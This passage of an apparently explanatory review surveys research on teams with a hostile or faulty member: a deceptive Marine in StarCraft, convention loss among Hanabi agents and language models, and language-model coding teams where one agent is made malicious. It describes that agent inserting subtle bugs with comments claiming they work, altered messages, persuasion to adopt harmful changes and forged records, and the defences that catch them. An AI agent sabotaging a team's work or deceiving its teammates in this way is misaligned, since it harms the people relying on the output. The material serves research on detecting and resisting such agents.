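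- a game in which two agents should choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other
- a foraging task for four agents, who have to combine to collect food
- a StarCraft battle between four Marines and three enemies.

The StarCraft battle avoids the main problem with Lin and colleagues' experiment. If one of the four Marines turns hostile, the other three still have an even fight against three enemies. The hostile Marine also can't shoot its own side. In the foraging task, the researchers turned off collisions so that an adversary couldn't block the others. These choices leave an adversary little room for direct damage, so to do more than withhold its help, it has to mislead its teammates.

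The adversary could mislead teams that lacked the new defence. In one battle, the adversary, a Marine, moved downwards and two teammates followed, leaving a single Marine to face three enemies. This happened with agents trained by MADDPG and by M3DDPG, a variant meant to make them robust. In another battle, the adversary moved forward as if to protect two damaged teammates. They retreated, which would have been sensible if it had really been protecting them, but this left a weaker Marine exposed, and the enemy killed it.

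With the belief network, the team's reward under attack was close to the maximum in all three tasks. It matched the reward of a version given the true types, so the network's estimates were apparently good enough for these tasks. When every agent was loyal, the team also did about as well as ordinary MAPPO. Under attack, badly damaged Marines stepped back while a healthier one moved forward to protect them, and the team concentrated its fire.

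The most informative comparison is with a version that trained against adversaries but had no belief network. It did worse, and its Marines were the ones that retreated behind a false protector. Memory may explain some of the difference, though. The published settings list policy networks without memory for both versions, so the belief network may have been the only component that tracked earlier steps.

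The defended agents still learned together for a shared reward, with a central critic. Jointly trained teams can therefore resist being misled by one hostile member, at least when the teams are small. Whether the agents met hostile teammates in training seems to matter more than whether they trained jointly.

### Limits of the defence

Li and colleagues tested teams of only two or four agents, with at most one hostile member, whose type never changed during an episode. An adversary that behaved loyally until a decisive moment would be harder to defend against. A newly trained adversary could have learned to do this and did not defeat the team, but waiting may have gained it little in such short tasks. The proof that training converges relies on strong assumptions, including that a stable solution exists and that every situation occurs infinitely often.

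It is also unclear how well the defence handles false observations. In the original tests, the team coped with noise in one agent's observations even though it had not trained for this. The researchers argue that false observations do harm by causing bad actions, which the team had learned to handle. In the later hyperparameter study, however, Li and colleagues describe policies trained with this defence as still vulnerable to disturbed observations. Both claims could be true if noise in one agent's observations leaves its teammates' beliefs intact, while noise in every agent's observations corrupts the evidence for all their beliefs.

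The number of possible threats grows quickly with team size. Ten robots can divide into loyal and hostile members in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, but assuming at most one attacker reduces this to 11. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* argues that training against many separate threats leaves too little practice with each. It instead trains agents without an adversary and penalizes them when their actions depend too heavily on what they have observed so far. On real robots, this did 14.29% better than the best competing method. With a suitable penalty, the agents cooperated as well as before or slightly better.

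Training against adversaries can also prevent a team from learning its task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that simple forms of adversarial training in cooperative games reward agents for sabotaging their own task, which stops further learning. To prevent this, the paper allows only policies that would be the best response to some possible partner. Li and colleagues similarly found that M3DDPG could not learn to cooperate when its simulated disturbances were too large.

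Having more than one hostile member does not necessarily make the problem harder. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), up to four of six agents defected by taking more than their share of a common benefit. A single defector was the worst case, and coalitions of two or more gained almost nothing from defecting because fewer cooperators were left to exploit. Agents trained against a defector that kept learning were also harder to exploit than agents trained against a fixed one. Training against a whole population of learning defectors instead of one made no measurable difference. But a coalition trying only to make the team fail, rather than to gain a larger share as these defectors did, would not be limited by how much was left to take.

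## Unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi

The StarCraft and robot experiments added a hostile member to a team rather than a competent stranger, so they couldn't measure convention loss directly. Researchers have tested teams with competent strangers many times in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with no enemy. All the players in these tests pursue the same goal, so sabotage can't explain a drop in score when one of them is replaced.

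### How a hint becomes a code

Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. Two to five players build one stack per colour, in ascending order from 1, and earn a point for each card they place, up to 25. Each player holds four or five cards and sees everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card restores one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

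Hints in Hanabi are limited, and each reveals little if taken literally. A player who learns that a card is green still doesn't know whether it can be played. A team does better if its hints also carry agreed meanings, and agents that train together can settle on almost any meaning. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe an agent that named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

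A game with two signals shows how much a pair can lose when their conventions differ. Alice can see which of Bob's two cards he should play, but she can send only signal A or signal B. In one code, A means the left card and B means the right, and the other code reverses these meanings. The pair scores 1 if both players use the same code and 0 if they don't, because Bob then always plays the wrong card. Nothing in training favours either code, so about half of all separately trained agents learn each one. Two agents from different runs therefore match with probability ½, which makes the average cross-play score ½. The self-play score is 1, so the convention loss is ½, even though every agent is competent.

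The loss grows with the number of signals. With *k* cards and *k* signals, there are *k*! one-to-one codes, and two codes picked at random agree on an average of one signal, whatever *k* is. The cross-play score therefore averages 1/*k*, the same as if Bob had guessed. In two-player Hanabi, there are ten different hints (five colours and five ranks), and Bob can play or discard any of his five cards, which gives him ten possible actions. If every hint were always legal and its literal content didn't matter, a pair could choose from 10! (about 3.6 million) one-to-one codes.

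### What trained agents lose

Hu and colleagues measured the loss in the real game with two players. They started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which at the time had the best self-play results of any reinforcement-learning method in Hanabi. They trained 12 agents with each of four versions of SAD, three runs for each of four network designs, and had each pair play 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Convention loss |
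|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

With plain SAD, changing partners cut the score by 89%. The new partner was trained the same way and played just as well with its own teammate, so it counts as an equally able stranger. This is the clearest evidence so far for the convention account, because neither missing work nor hostility can explain any of the drop.

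Other-Play prevents codes that depend on particular colours. All five colours in Hanabi follow the same rules, so renaming them doesn't change the game. In every training game, Other-Play gives each agent its own random renaming. When Alice hints "red", Bob may receive the hint as "blue". A code in which red means "play your second card" therefore fails, and the agents learn to use signals that still work when colours are renamed.

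Ordinary self-play trains a pair of policies to maximise the expected score J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all renamings φ, of which there are 5! = 120 for the colours.

A smaller game shows why Other-Play can prefer a choice that looks worse. Two players who can't talk each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever, except that one lever is worth only 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine better levers and score 1 with their training partner. With a stranger they match once in nine attempts, averaging 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can also single out. They score 0.1 points less than self-play agents with their training partner, but 0.79 more with a stranger.

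The renaming doesn't prevent every code. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works under any renaming. Leaving out the worst of the 12 agents raises the average cross-play score in the second row of the table from 15.32 to 18.28. Separate runs can also disagree about whether to signal with ranks or colours. For example, if the red stack has reached 2 and Bob has just drawn the red 3, some agents hint "3" to make him play it, while others hint "red".

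The extra task required agents to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard, but nothing about their partners. This alone raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 17.65. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what hints literally reveal. Convention loss can therefore vary widely among teams that all trained together and score 24 in self-play.

Partners trained by the same method are also only a mild test of how an agent plays with strangers. Hu and colleagues had 20 people from a board game club each play one game with an ordinary self-play agent and one with an Other-Play agent. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, but 9.15 with people. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people. It outscored the self-play agent in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the same deck and tied in two.

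### Agents that take hints literally

Other-Play needs a list of the features that designers can rename. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't need one. The agent learns to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them all at random, while assuming that the partner will play well from now on.

A hint chosen at random says nothing about the giver's intentions. If the hint is "green", the agent learns which of its cards are green and nothing more. Training enforces this in three steps:

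1. The agent observes the game so far, including the hint.
2. A second network draws a possible hand for the agent from all those that fit the literal information.
3. The training procedure simulates the next moves with that invented hand and uses the result to update the agent's estimate of how good its action was.

Suppose every "green" hint has come when the agent's second card was playable. The invented hands don't contain this pattern, so the agent can't learn it. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on their literal content.

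Hu and colleagues also tested the method in a game much like the one with two signals. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Ten self-play agents all learned to use the bulb, but they didn't all use it to mean the same thing. When the researchers paired them with one another, about half the pairs scored +10 and the rest −10. With Off-Belief Learning, every pair removed the barrier and scored 5.

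The method has levels. A level-1 agent interprets past actions as random, a level-2 agent interprets them as those of a level-1 agent, and so on. Hu and colleagues proved that each level has only one solution once the level below is fixed. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from errors in training. The Hanabi scores bear this out:

| Players | Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Difference |
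|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 2.37 |
| 2 | Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 0.07 |
| 2 | Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 0.34 |
| 3 | Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 6.62 |
| 3 | Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Off-Belief, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 0.36 |

In the three-player cross-play games, each agent came from a different run, so the 6.62-point loss is for a team in which no two agents had trained together. Replacing only one member might reduce the score by less.

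The level-1 agents score nearly 21 points without conventions. Conventions add about three points in self-play, but the SAD agents that relied on private conventions lost more than 21 points with a new partner.

These agents learn by playing with copies of themselves for a shared reward, so joint training doesn't have to produce private codes. But they still score lower with very different partners. Hu and colleagues trained a "Clone Bot" on about 240,000 recorded two-player games to imitate people. Two Clone Bots scored 21.01 and two level-4 agents scored 24.10, but a Clone Bot with a level-4 agent scored only 16.76. The mixed team did worse than either unmixed team, which differences in ability can't easily explain.

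### One Grok 3 Mini among o4-mini players

By that standard, the language models in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) did well. The study tested 17 models in teams of two to five. Each player was a separate copy of a model that received the game state as text and picked a legal move. The only messages players could exchange were the game's own hints.

In the cross-play test, each player also kept written notes on what everyone knew and got them back on its next turn. With these notes, teams of xAI's Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. Ramesh and colleagues then put one Grok 3 Mini into teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. These mixed teams scored between the two single-model averages. Where Grok 3 Mini took only a fifth of the turns, adding it raised the team's score by about 1.7 points.

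Ramesh and colleagues generally played ten games for each team size, or 40 per model, but they give no separate count for the mixed teams. They call the result "preliminary evidence", although they write in their introduction that cross-play "reliably" falls between the two self-play scores. The cautious wording fits better. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between games (an invented but modest figure), an average over ten games has a standard error of about 1 point. Using the same ten deals for every team removes some of this noise. For comparison, Hu and colleagues played 5,000 games with each combination of agents in the Off-Belief tests.

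The newcomer, Grok 3 Mini, was also a stronger player than the one it replaced, so the test doesn't isolate convention loss. The gain of 1.7 points could mean that its skill added 1.7 points and its unfamiliar habits did no harm, or that its skill added 3 points and its habits lost 1.3. The self-play scores suggest a limit on this loss. If one strong player can at best lift the team to the level of an all-Grok team, and the difference between the two models is about the same at every team size, then its skill added no more than 3.6 points and the convention loss was no more than about 1.9. That is well below the 6.62 points in the three-player Other-Play teams and the 21.45 points for SAD.

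Only this pair of models was mixed, always with a single Grok 3 Mini. An older benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) tested models of the GPT-4 generation and concluded that language-model agents cope with unseen partners, unlike agents trained by reinforcement learning. They also found that the models struggled in Hanabi, where players have to consider what their partners believe and intend.

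### Did the language models have any conventions to lose?

A team that coordinates badly loses little when a partner changes. The two language models scored 11.3 and 14.9 points, while Level-1 Off-Belief agents score nearly 21 using only the literal meaning of hints. The language models were therefore failing at something more basic than conventions, possibly memory. Ramesh and colleagues had another copy of o4-mini grade how accurately the players' notes tracked the game, on a scale that runs up to 1. Grok 3 Mini's notes got 0.459 and o4-mini's got 0.252.

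This explanation is incomplete, because the mixed teams still had room to do worse. Mismatched SAD agents averaged 2.52, and nothing similar happened to the language models. But in the Off-Belief tests, a team that loses its third life scores zero, while Ramesh and colleagues let it keep its points. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) scored the same 2,040 games between humans and AI agents both ways, and the average was 7.2 under the strict rule and 12.1 under the lenient one. Players who misread each other tend to play wrong cards and run out of lives, so the lenient rule leaves out part of the damage.

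The language models may also have used public conventions. Agashe and colleagues included the game's conventions in the description that they gave to every agent. Hanabi players also publish systems of conventions online, and models trained on large amounts of web text may have learned some of them. If so, language models work with strangers because they know the same conventions, having learned from much the same text. Their advantage could shrink with partners that learned differently, or if [joint training](#) gave them private conventions.

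Researchers could separate these explanations by instructing one model to signal with ranks and another with colours, without telling either about the other's instructions. In the Off-Belief tests, Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 points with a partner that preferred colour hints. If the two language models' scores dropped only slightly, the models would be adapting to each other during the game. If their scores collapsed too, their success with strangers would depend on sharing conventions from the start.

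The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may play better, perhaps partly by reading more into each other's hints. If so, their results with unfamiliar partners could get worse even as their self-play scores improve.

### Reading more into a hint than it says

In September 2026, Fukushima and colleagues measured how much a player gains by going beyond the literal meaning of hints. For every card played, they calculated the exact probability that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They then subtracted the share of plays that did fail from the average of these probabilities. The difference, called the convention gap, is zero over many games if the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content.

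In pairs of experienced human players, 31.4% of the cards played should have failed on a literal reading of the hints, but only 5.3% did, a gap of 26.2 percentage points. When people played with AI agents, the gap was 16.4 points and varied by agent. Two of the three agents, Full and Intentional, chose their hints by considering what the human would do in response. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without considering this. The failure rate expected from a literal reading was about the same with all three, but 34.4% of people's plays failed with Outer and only 14.4% with Full. Two participants supplied more than half of the human plays in these games, but the difference between Outer and Full also appeared among people who had played with both.

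The most informative plays were of cards that no hint had pointed to, though these were only 5% of the total. Based on the literal information in the hints, such a card should have failed 68.5% of the time in human pairs, but it failed only 22.3% of the time. With AI partners, it should have failed 72.2% of the time but failed 84.3% of the time, so people did worse than the literal information predicts. They may have inferred something from the timing or absence of a hint that the AI agent had not meant to convey, although Fukushima and colleagues caution that the direction of the gap can't prove this. If this explanation is right, people were credulous towards a partner that was trying to help.

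### How openness to strangers could help a saboteur

None of these partners was hostile, so the language-model result provides no evidence about a deviant member. Openness to newcomers arguably even makes a deviant more dangerous.

Research on *ad hoc teamwork* develops agents that can join teammates they have never met. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out that this research normally assumes full cooperation, and that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from an unskilled partner. Their short position paper has no experiments, but it leads to the argument that an agent that adjusts to strangers will also adjust to a saboteur unless it can tell the two apart. This is because working with a stranger requires the agent to treat unusual behaviour as a different way of helping, and a saboteur's behaviour is also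 unusual.

In Off-Belief Learning, when a level-2 agent sees its partner avoid a move that looks good, it infers that the partner probably knows a reason against it. This inference is sensible when the partner is helpful, but a hostile partner could steer the agent away from good moves by deliberately avoiding them.

Fukushima and colleagues also calculated the convention gap for these agents, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how many plays would fail without shared conventions. On a literal reading of the hints, 24.1% of a level-5 agent's plays should fail, but only 2.4% do, because the agent correctly interprets its partner's choices. A pair makes about 25 plays per game. If the partner's choices stopped carrying extra information and the agents kept taking the same risks, about six plays per game would fail, and three failures end the game. At level 1, 7.8% of about 23 plays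 would fail, or 1.8 per game, which the team would often survive. A partner that chose its hints to mislead could do more harm than one whose choices carried no extra information.

The level-1 agent is also the best objection to the argument. It works almost perfectly with partners from other runs by not trusting their intentions at all. Hanabi only allows hints that are literally true, so a saboteur can't deceive an agent that reads them literally. An agent can therefore work well with strangers without being credulous. But this caution lowers scores, and it lowers them more with friendly strangers who are less similar. With the Clone Bot, level-1 agents scored 13.56 and level-4 agents 16.76.

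These studies don't yet show where language models fall on this scale, because Fukushima and colleagues didn't test any. Ramesh and colleagues have published logs of 1,520 games, which might be enough to calculate the gap. Outside Hanabi, a literal reader loses that protection, because messages in natural language can be false.

A direct test in Hanabi would have to restrict the saboteur, because a hostile player can end the game by playing three wrong cards, and the score then can't be used to judge how its teammates responded. If the saboteur could only give hints, nearly all the harm beyond the loss of its own contribution would come from teammates misreading those hints.

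A saboteur is also harder to identify among strangers. In the earlier example of the Marine that walks away from the enemy, a single such move raised the probability of hostility from 14% to 67%, because loyal Marines did this only 5% of the time. If the loyal teammates are instead strangers with varied habits, who walk away 30% of the time (again an invented figure), the same move raises the probability only to 25%, and a second one only to 40%. A co-trained team can treat a departure from its conventions as a warning, but a team of strangers needs much more evidence to tell a saboteur from a newcomer with different habits.

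## One faulty worker in a language-model work team

The partners in the Hanabi experiments were cooperative, and the rules kept their hints truthful. A team of language models that writes software has neither safeguard. Its members exchange free text, so a faulty programmer can hand over a program with a hidden bug and write in a comment that it works. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents*, put one such worker into each of six existing systems and measured how much worse the team's final work became.

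### Six teams and one bad worker

The researchers grouped the systems by how messages travel between the agents:

- Linear: each agent passes its work on to the next, as on an assembly line. MetaGPT copies the roles of a software company with five agents, and Self-collaboration has analysts, coders and testers.
- Flat: the agents talk back and forth. In Camel, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. In SPP, a single model plays three characters who work together.
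- Hierarchical: some agents talk back and forth, while other messages go only one way. In MAD, two agents debate and a judge gives the final answer. AgentVerse recruits agents to suit the task and has them work over several rounds.

The experiments used four kinds of task: 164 short programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with a hidden trap, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare, with human graders' verdicts taken as correct. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. One agent in each team was faulty, normally the one that did the actual work, such as the coder, and its teammates were not warned.

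Huang and colleagues used two methods to make an agent faulty. In AutoTransform, a language model reads the agent's profile (the text describing its job), lists mistakes that teammates would probably miss, and writes a new profile that keeps the job but has the agent make those mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent itself unchanged and alters its messages on the way to its teammates. The experimenter sets what share of the messages to alter and what share of the lines in each. In the main programming tests, AutoInject altered a fifth of the lines in every message. Many of the changes were small, such as starting a loop at 1 when it should start at 0.

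Both methods are much cruder than the attack on the gathering robots, because neither involves training against the team.

### How much the teams lost

All scores run from 0 to 100, and the table gives the average number of points lost.

| Structure | GPT-3.5, new profile | GPT-3.5, altered messages | GPT-4o, new profile | GPT-4o, altered messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |
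| Flat | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |

These figures come from the version that Huang and colleagues published at the ICML conference in 2025. Their first preprint reported much larger losses. For example, with a rewritten profile, hierarchical GPT-3.5 teams lost 23.6% of their original score in the preprint, compared with 12.1% in the published version.

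A rewritten profile did more than twice as much damage to linear teams with GPT-4o as with GPT-3.5, probably because the stronger model was better at sabotage. Huang and colleagues observed that a faulty GPT-3.5 agent tended to lose track of its harmful instructions once teammates asked it to correct its mistakes.

The averages somewhat exaggerate the advantage of hierarchy, because they give every pairing of a system with a task the same weight. Programming was the most vulnerable task, and it makes up two-fifths of the linear and flat averages but only a quarter of the hierarchical one. The programming scores alone, here for GPT-3.5 with altered messages, allow a fairer comparison:

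| System | Structure | Intact | One faulty worker | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

Linear and flat teams did about equally badly here. AgentVerse started from a higher score than MetaGPT but lost as many points, so only MAD stands out. With two systems per structure, it is hard to say whether hierarchy or something more specific protected MAD.

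Hierarchical teams also lost least in smaller tests with Llama-3.1-70B and with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The order of the flat and linear teams changed, however. With altered messages, the flat Llama teams lost 40.2 points and the linear ones lost 35.1.

Across all systems and both models, teams lost 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in text evaluation and 4.7 in translation. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the rigour of programming and arithmetic, where a small mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A translation with one wrong word still scores well, because the score measures similarity to a reference translation.

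However, a small loss doesn't always mean that teammates protected the work. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the profile of a GPT-3.5 agent working alone, its translation score stayed at 68.42, so a team had nothing to recover from. In text evaluation, by contrast, a lone agent's score fell from 41.3 to 18.8, while teams' scores fell only from 46.3 to 43.1.

### Why a chain's score is hard to interpret

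Suppose a coder in a linear team writes a program with a bug, a tester reads it, and the finished program fails. The tester may have been credulous and believed the coder. Or the tester may have noticed the bug but had no way to fix it, in which case the team failed because it lacked the good program a loyal coder would have written.

A simple formula shows the problem. Let *g* be the share of the faulty coder's programs that work anyway, *n* the chance that a later agent notices when a program is wrong, and *r* the chance that noticing leads to a working repair. If later agents never spoil a good program, the team's score is

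S = g + (1 − g) · n · r

Credulity lowers *n*. But if nobody after the coder can edit the program, *r* is zero and the score is *g*, however many bugs the tester notices.

The lost contribution is just as ambiguous, because it depends on what "absent" means. If the experimenter removes the coder and leaves the chain as it was, the team produces no program and scores zero. Lost contribution then takes up the whole range, as in the two-cook kitchen, and the saboteur appears to help because some of its programs work. If the experimenter instead lets another agent take over the coding, the team loses very little, because every agent is a copy of the same model.

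Language-model teams differ from the StarCraft army in this respect. Four units can't become five, but one copy of GPT-4o can write the whole program. The scores of single agents therefore give a rough floor for a team that is prepared for the absence. In programming, averaged over the six systems:

| Model | Team intact | One agent alone | Team, new profile | Team, altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
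| GPT-3.5 | 64.7 | 58.4 | 44.9 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7 | 78.8 | 58.5 | 60.2 |

By this estimate, the lost contribution is at most 6.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.9 for GPT-4o. The added harm is at least 13.6 points in every case and about 20 with GPT-4o. Teams with a faulty worker did worse than one loyal agent working alone. The first preprint took its single-agent scores from other papers, so small differences may mean little.

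That still leaves open how much of the added harm comes from agents trusting the faulty worker too readily, and how much comes directly from the bad program passing through a chain that can't change it.

### Letting someone correct the work

McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, ran the test the formula requires. They rebuilt the MetaGPT chain with newer open models and told the engineer agent to insert subtle bugs. In one version, a quality-assurance agent wrote a report on the code but no agent could act on it, so *r* was zero by design. In the other, the quality-assurance agent had to state whether the code had problems, and if it reported any, a "fixer" at the end of the chain rewrote the code.

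With the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, the chain solved 160 of the 164 programming problems when the engineer was loyal. A malicious engineer cut this to 72 when nobody could edit the code. With the fixer, the chain solved 159 despite the malicious engineer. The two added steps repaired a net 87 of the 92 faulty programs, even though the fixer and the malicious engineer were the same model.

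The damage without a fixer grew with the size of the model, from nothing at 0.8 billion parameters to 20.7 points at 9 billion and 53.7 at 27 billion. The smallest model failed most problems anyway and wasn't capable enough to sabotage the work. The largest Gemma 3 model showed the same pattern less strongly, losing 23.8 points without a fixer and 2.4 with one.

McAllister and colleagues conclude that the weakness of linear teams may come more from a missing correction step than from the linear structure. They say that the chains in the earlier study had no such step, which is not quite true of Self-collaboration, because it runs its code through a compiler. It lost only 0.6 points to syntax errors but 35.3 points to errors that left the code runnable and wrong, since a compiler can't check whether a program does what it is meant to do.

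Huang and colleagues had already found that correction works when they tested two additions to the teams. The Challenger is a passage in each agent's profile that lets the agent dispute messages it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects mistakes. When one agent's profile was rewritten to make it faulty, the Self-collaboration team scored 43.3, compared with 76.2 for the intact team. The Challenger raised the score to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4, and both together to 75.0. Using both therefore recovered 96.4% of the loss, the best result in the study. When one agent's messages were altered instead, the two together recovered 93%. The additions made almost no difference when no agent was faulty.

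The Challenger adds no agent and no new information, yet it recovered 83% of the loss by itself, so the agents could already find most of the bugs. It is less clear why they had let the bugs through. Permission to dispute a colleague's work lets an agent act on a bug it has noticed (a higher *r*), but it also prompts the agent to look for bugs (a higher *n*). The new instructions to the quality-assurance agent also have both effects. Counting how often that agent's report named the bug in the version without a fixer could separate the two effects. This would need no new experiment, because McAllister and colleagues have published the full transcripts.

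Their study is the closest to a replication with 2026 models, but it covers only one structure and one task, and they call larger models the most pressing open question. The 164 problems have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned the solutions. Bugs in a large code base would be harder to find.

### Comparing independent versions

A fixer that can solve 97% of the problems itself is in effect a second coder, because it can work out what the program should do and compare that with what it received. MAD has this redundancy built in, because the judge always receives an answer from each of the two debaters. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience of hierarchical teams to this arrangement, in which a higher-level agent sees several versions of the same work.

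By a rough calculation, the judge preferred the loyal debater's answer in about 92% of the cases where it was right (53.7/58.4). This assumes that the loyal debater solves 58.4% of the problems, as a single agent does, and that the faulty one solves none. The faulty debater sometimes had the right answer too, so the true share is probably lower.

An added error can even help when agents check each other's work. In one Camel conversation, a program for the Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake when AutoInject added a second one just below it. The instructing agent noticed only the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the other agent then fixed both. Huang and colleagues also suspect that a strange error can stop two debating agents from repeating themselves, which copies of one model tend to do.

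Altered messages raised the score in 10 of the 36 combinations of system, task and model, all with MAD, Camel or AgentVerse. Rewritten profiles raised it in only one. But eight of the ten gains were in translation and text evaluation, where errors did little harm anyway. The tests were also so small that one changed verdict moves a text-evaluation score by 1.25 points, so some of these gains may be due to chance.

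A team's ability to make comparisons matters more than the name of its structure. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs with three newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash. Flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of the disrupted runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. This reverses the earlier ranking, but the labels mean different things in this study. The supervisor in its hierarchical team depends on one worker's report, while its flat team also sends the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the decision. Switching to the flat layout turned 19% to 27% of the failed runs into successes, compared with at most 4.5% for switching to another model.

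However, that second route starts from the same worker. It helps when a message is lost or garbled on the way, but a dishonest worker would send the same false evidence along both routes. Independent versions of the evidence have to come from different agents, and preferably from different sources. Similarly, *ResMAS* (2026) finds that teams with more members and more links between them hold up better when agents fail at random. But a saboteur doesn't fail at random, and more links give it more teammates to mislead.

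*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests teams in which no two agents do the same job. The benchmark has 300 adversarial cases in five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. Each team has four specialists. The legal team, for instance, has a researcher, a case analyst, a drafter and a compliance checker. The attacks are of six types, and several target the user's request or the documents that agents read. The closest match to a single faulty worker is the "Byzantine agent", whose instructions make it give wrong or nonsensical output.

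Ten models, from GPT-4 to Qwen3, worked in three arrangements of the AutoGen framework. The Byzantine attack succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and arrangement. Averaged over the models, it succeeded in about 44% of cases with a central coordinator and 47% both when agents took turns in a fixed order and when each agent chose the next. A coordinator made almost no difference, which fits the explanation based on comparison, since a coordinator that receives only one report on each part of a task has nothing to compare it with.

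These percentages count how often the attack achieved its purpose, as judged mainly by a language model, so they can't be compared with the performance drops of 5.5 and 23.7 points in the earlier study. Kavathekar and colleagues measured ordinary performance only on separate, harmless tasks and never ran the adversarial cases with the faulty agent removed, so their results don't separate the loss of that agent's contribution from the harm it added.

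### Believing a colleague's report

Some of the evidence does concern credulity. In one example, agents found a bug when the code had no comment, but overlooked the same bug and went on to the next step when a comment said it had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems, though they don't say how often.

*AECP* (2026) describes a coding team built on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which one compromised worker told its colleagues that a harmful change was necessary for compatibility. The instruction reached loyal workers in 19 of 20 cases, and they adopted it in eight. Each case had three runs and counted as an adoption if the workers adopted the instruction in any of them, so the rate per run is between 13% and 40%. When the workers could share only files and not free-text messages, the instruction reached none of them. That restriction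 prevents this form of persuasion, but a compromised worker could still write the harmful change into the shared code.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) comes closest to separating poor judgement from a lack of evidence as causes of error. In a simulated chain, an attacker misled a worker agent, which then wrote a report for an "aggregator", the agent responsible for the final answer. The five aggregators included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials when they were given only the report, but made no errors in 780 trials when they also had the original source, even though the worker was still misled.

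Almost any aggregator would fail the first test, because it would have nothing to check the workers' reports against. The reports were always right when the workers were honest, so relying on them was reasonable. That reliance counts as credulity under the definition used here, but better judgement would hardly have helped.

Judgement did play a part in a second experiment. Claude Opus 5 had to answer questions from a store of files that contained forged records. When it read the files itself, it pointed out the forgery in all 180 trials and accepted the false claim once. When a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the files and reported back, Opus 5 accepted the claim in 75 trials. Many of the reports left out the signs of forgery, so the problem there was again a lack of evidence. But 96 reports mentioned that the record's origin was missing. Opus 5 still accepted the claim in 21 of those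 cases, so it trusted Haiku 4.5's summary more than it had trusted the same record when reading it directly.

The size of this effect depends on the forgery. Wang and Mannby also tried another forgery, which fooled Opus 5 in 175 of 180 trials when it read the files alone, and delegation made no difference. When a second Opus 5 read the first forgery, the team made no errors, so delegation by itself did no harm.

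Two simple remedies reduced the errors in a smaller test of 40 trials per condition. Requiring the reader to quote the original record cut the errors from 15 to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1. The difference between the two remedies could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave their teams no such warning, so part of the harm they measured may have arisen because the agents had little reason to doubt one another.

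## A saboteur in a group discussion

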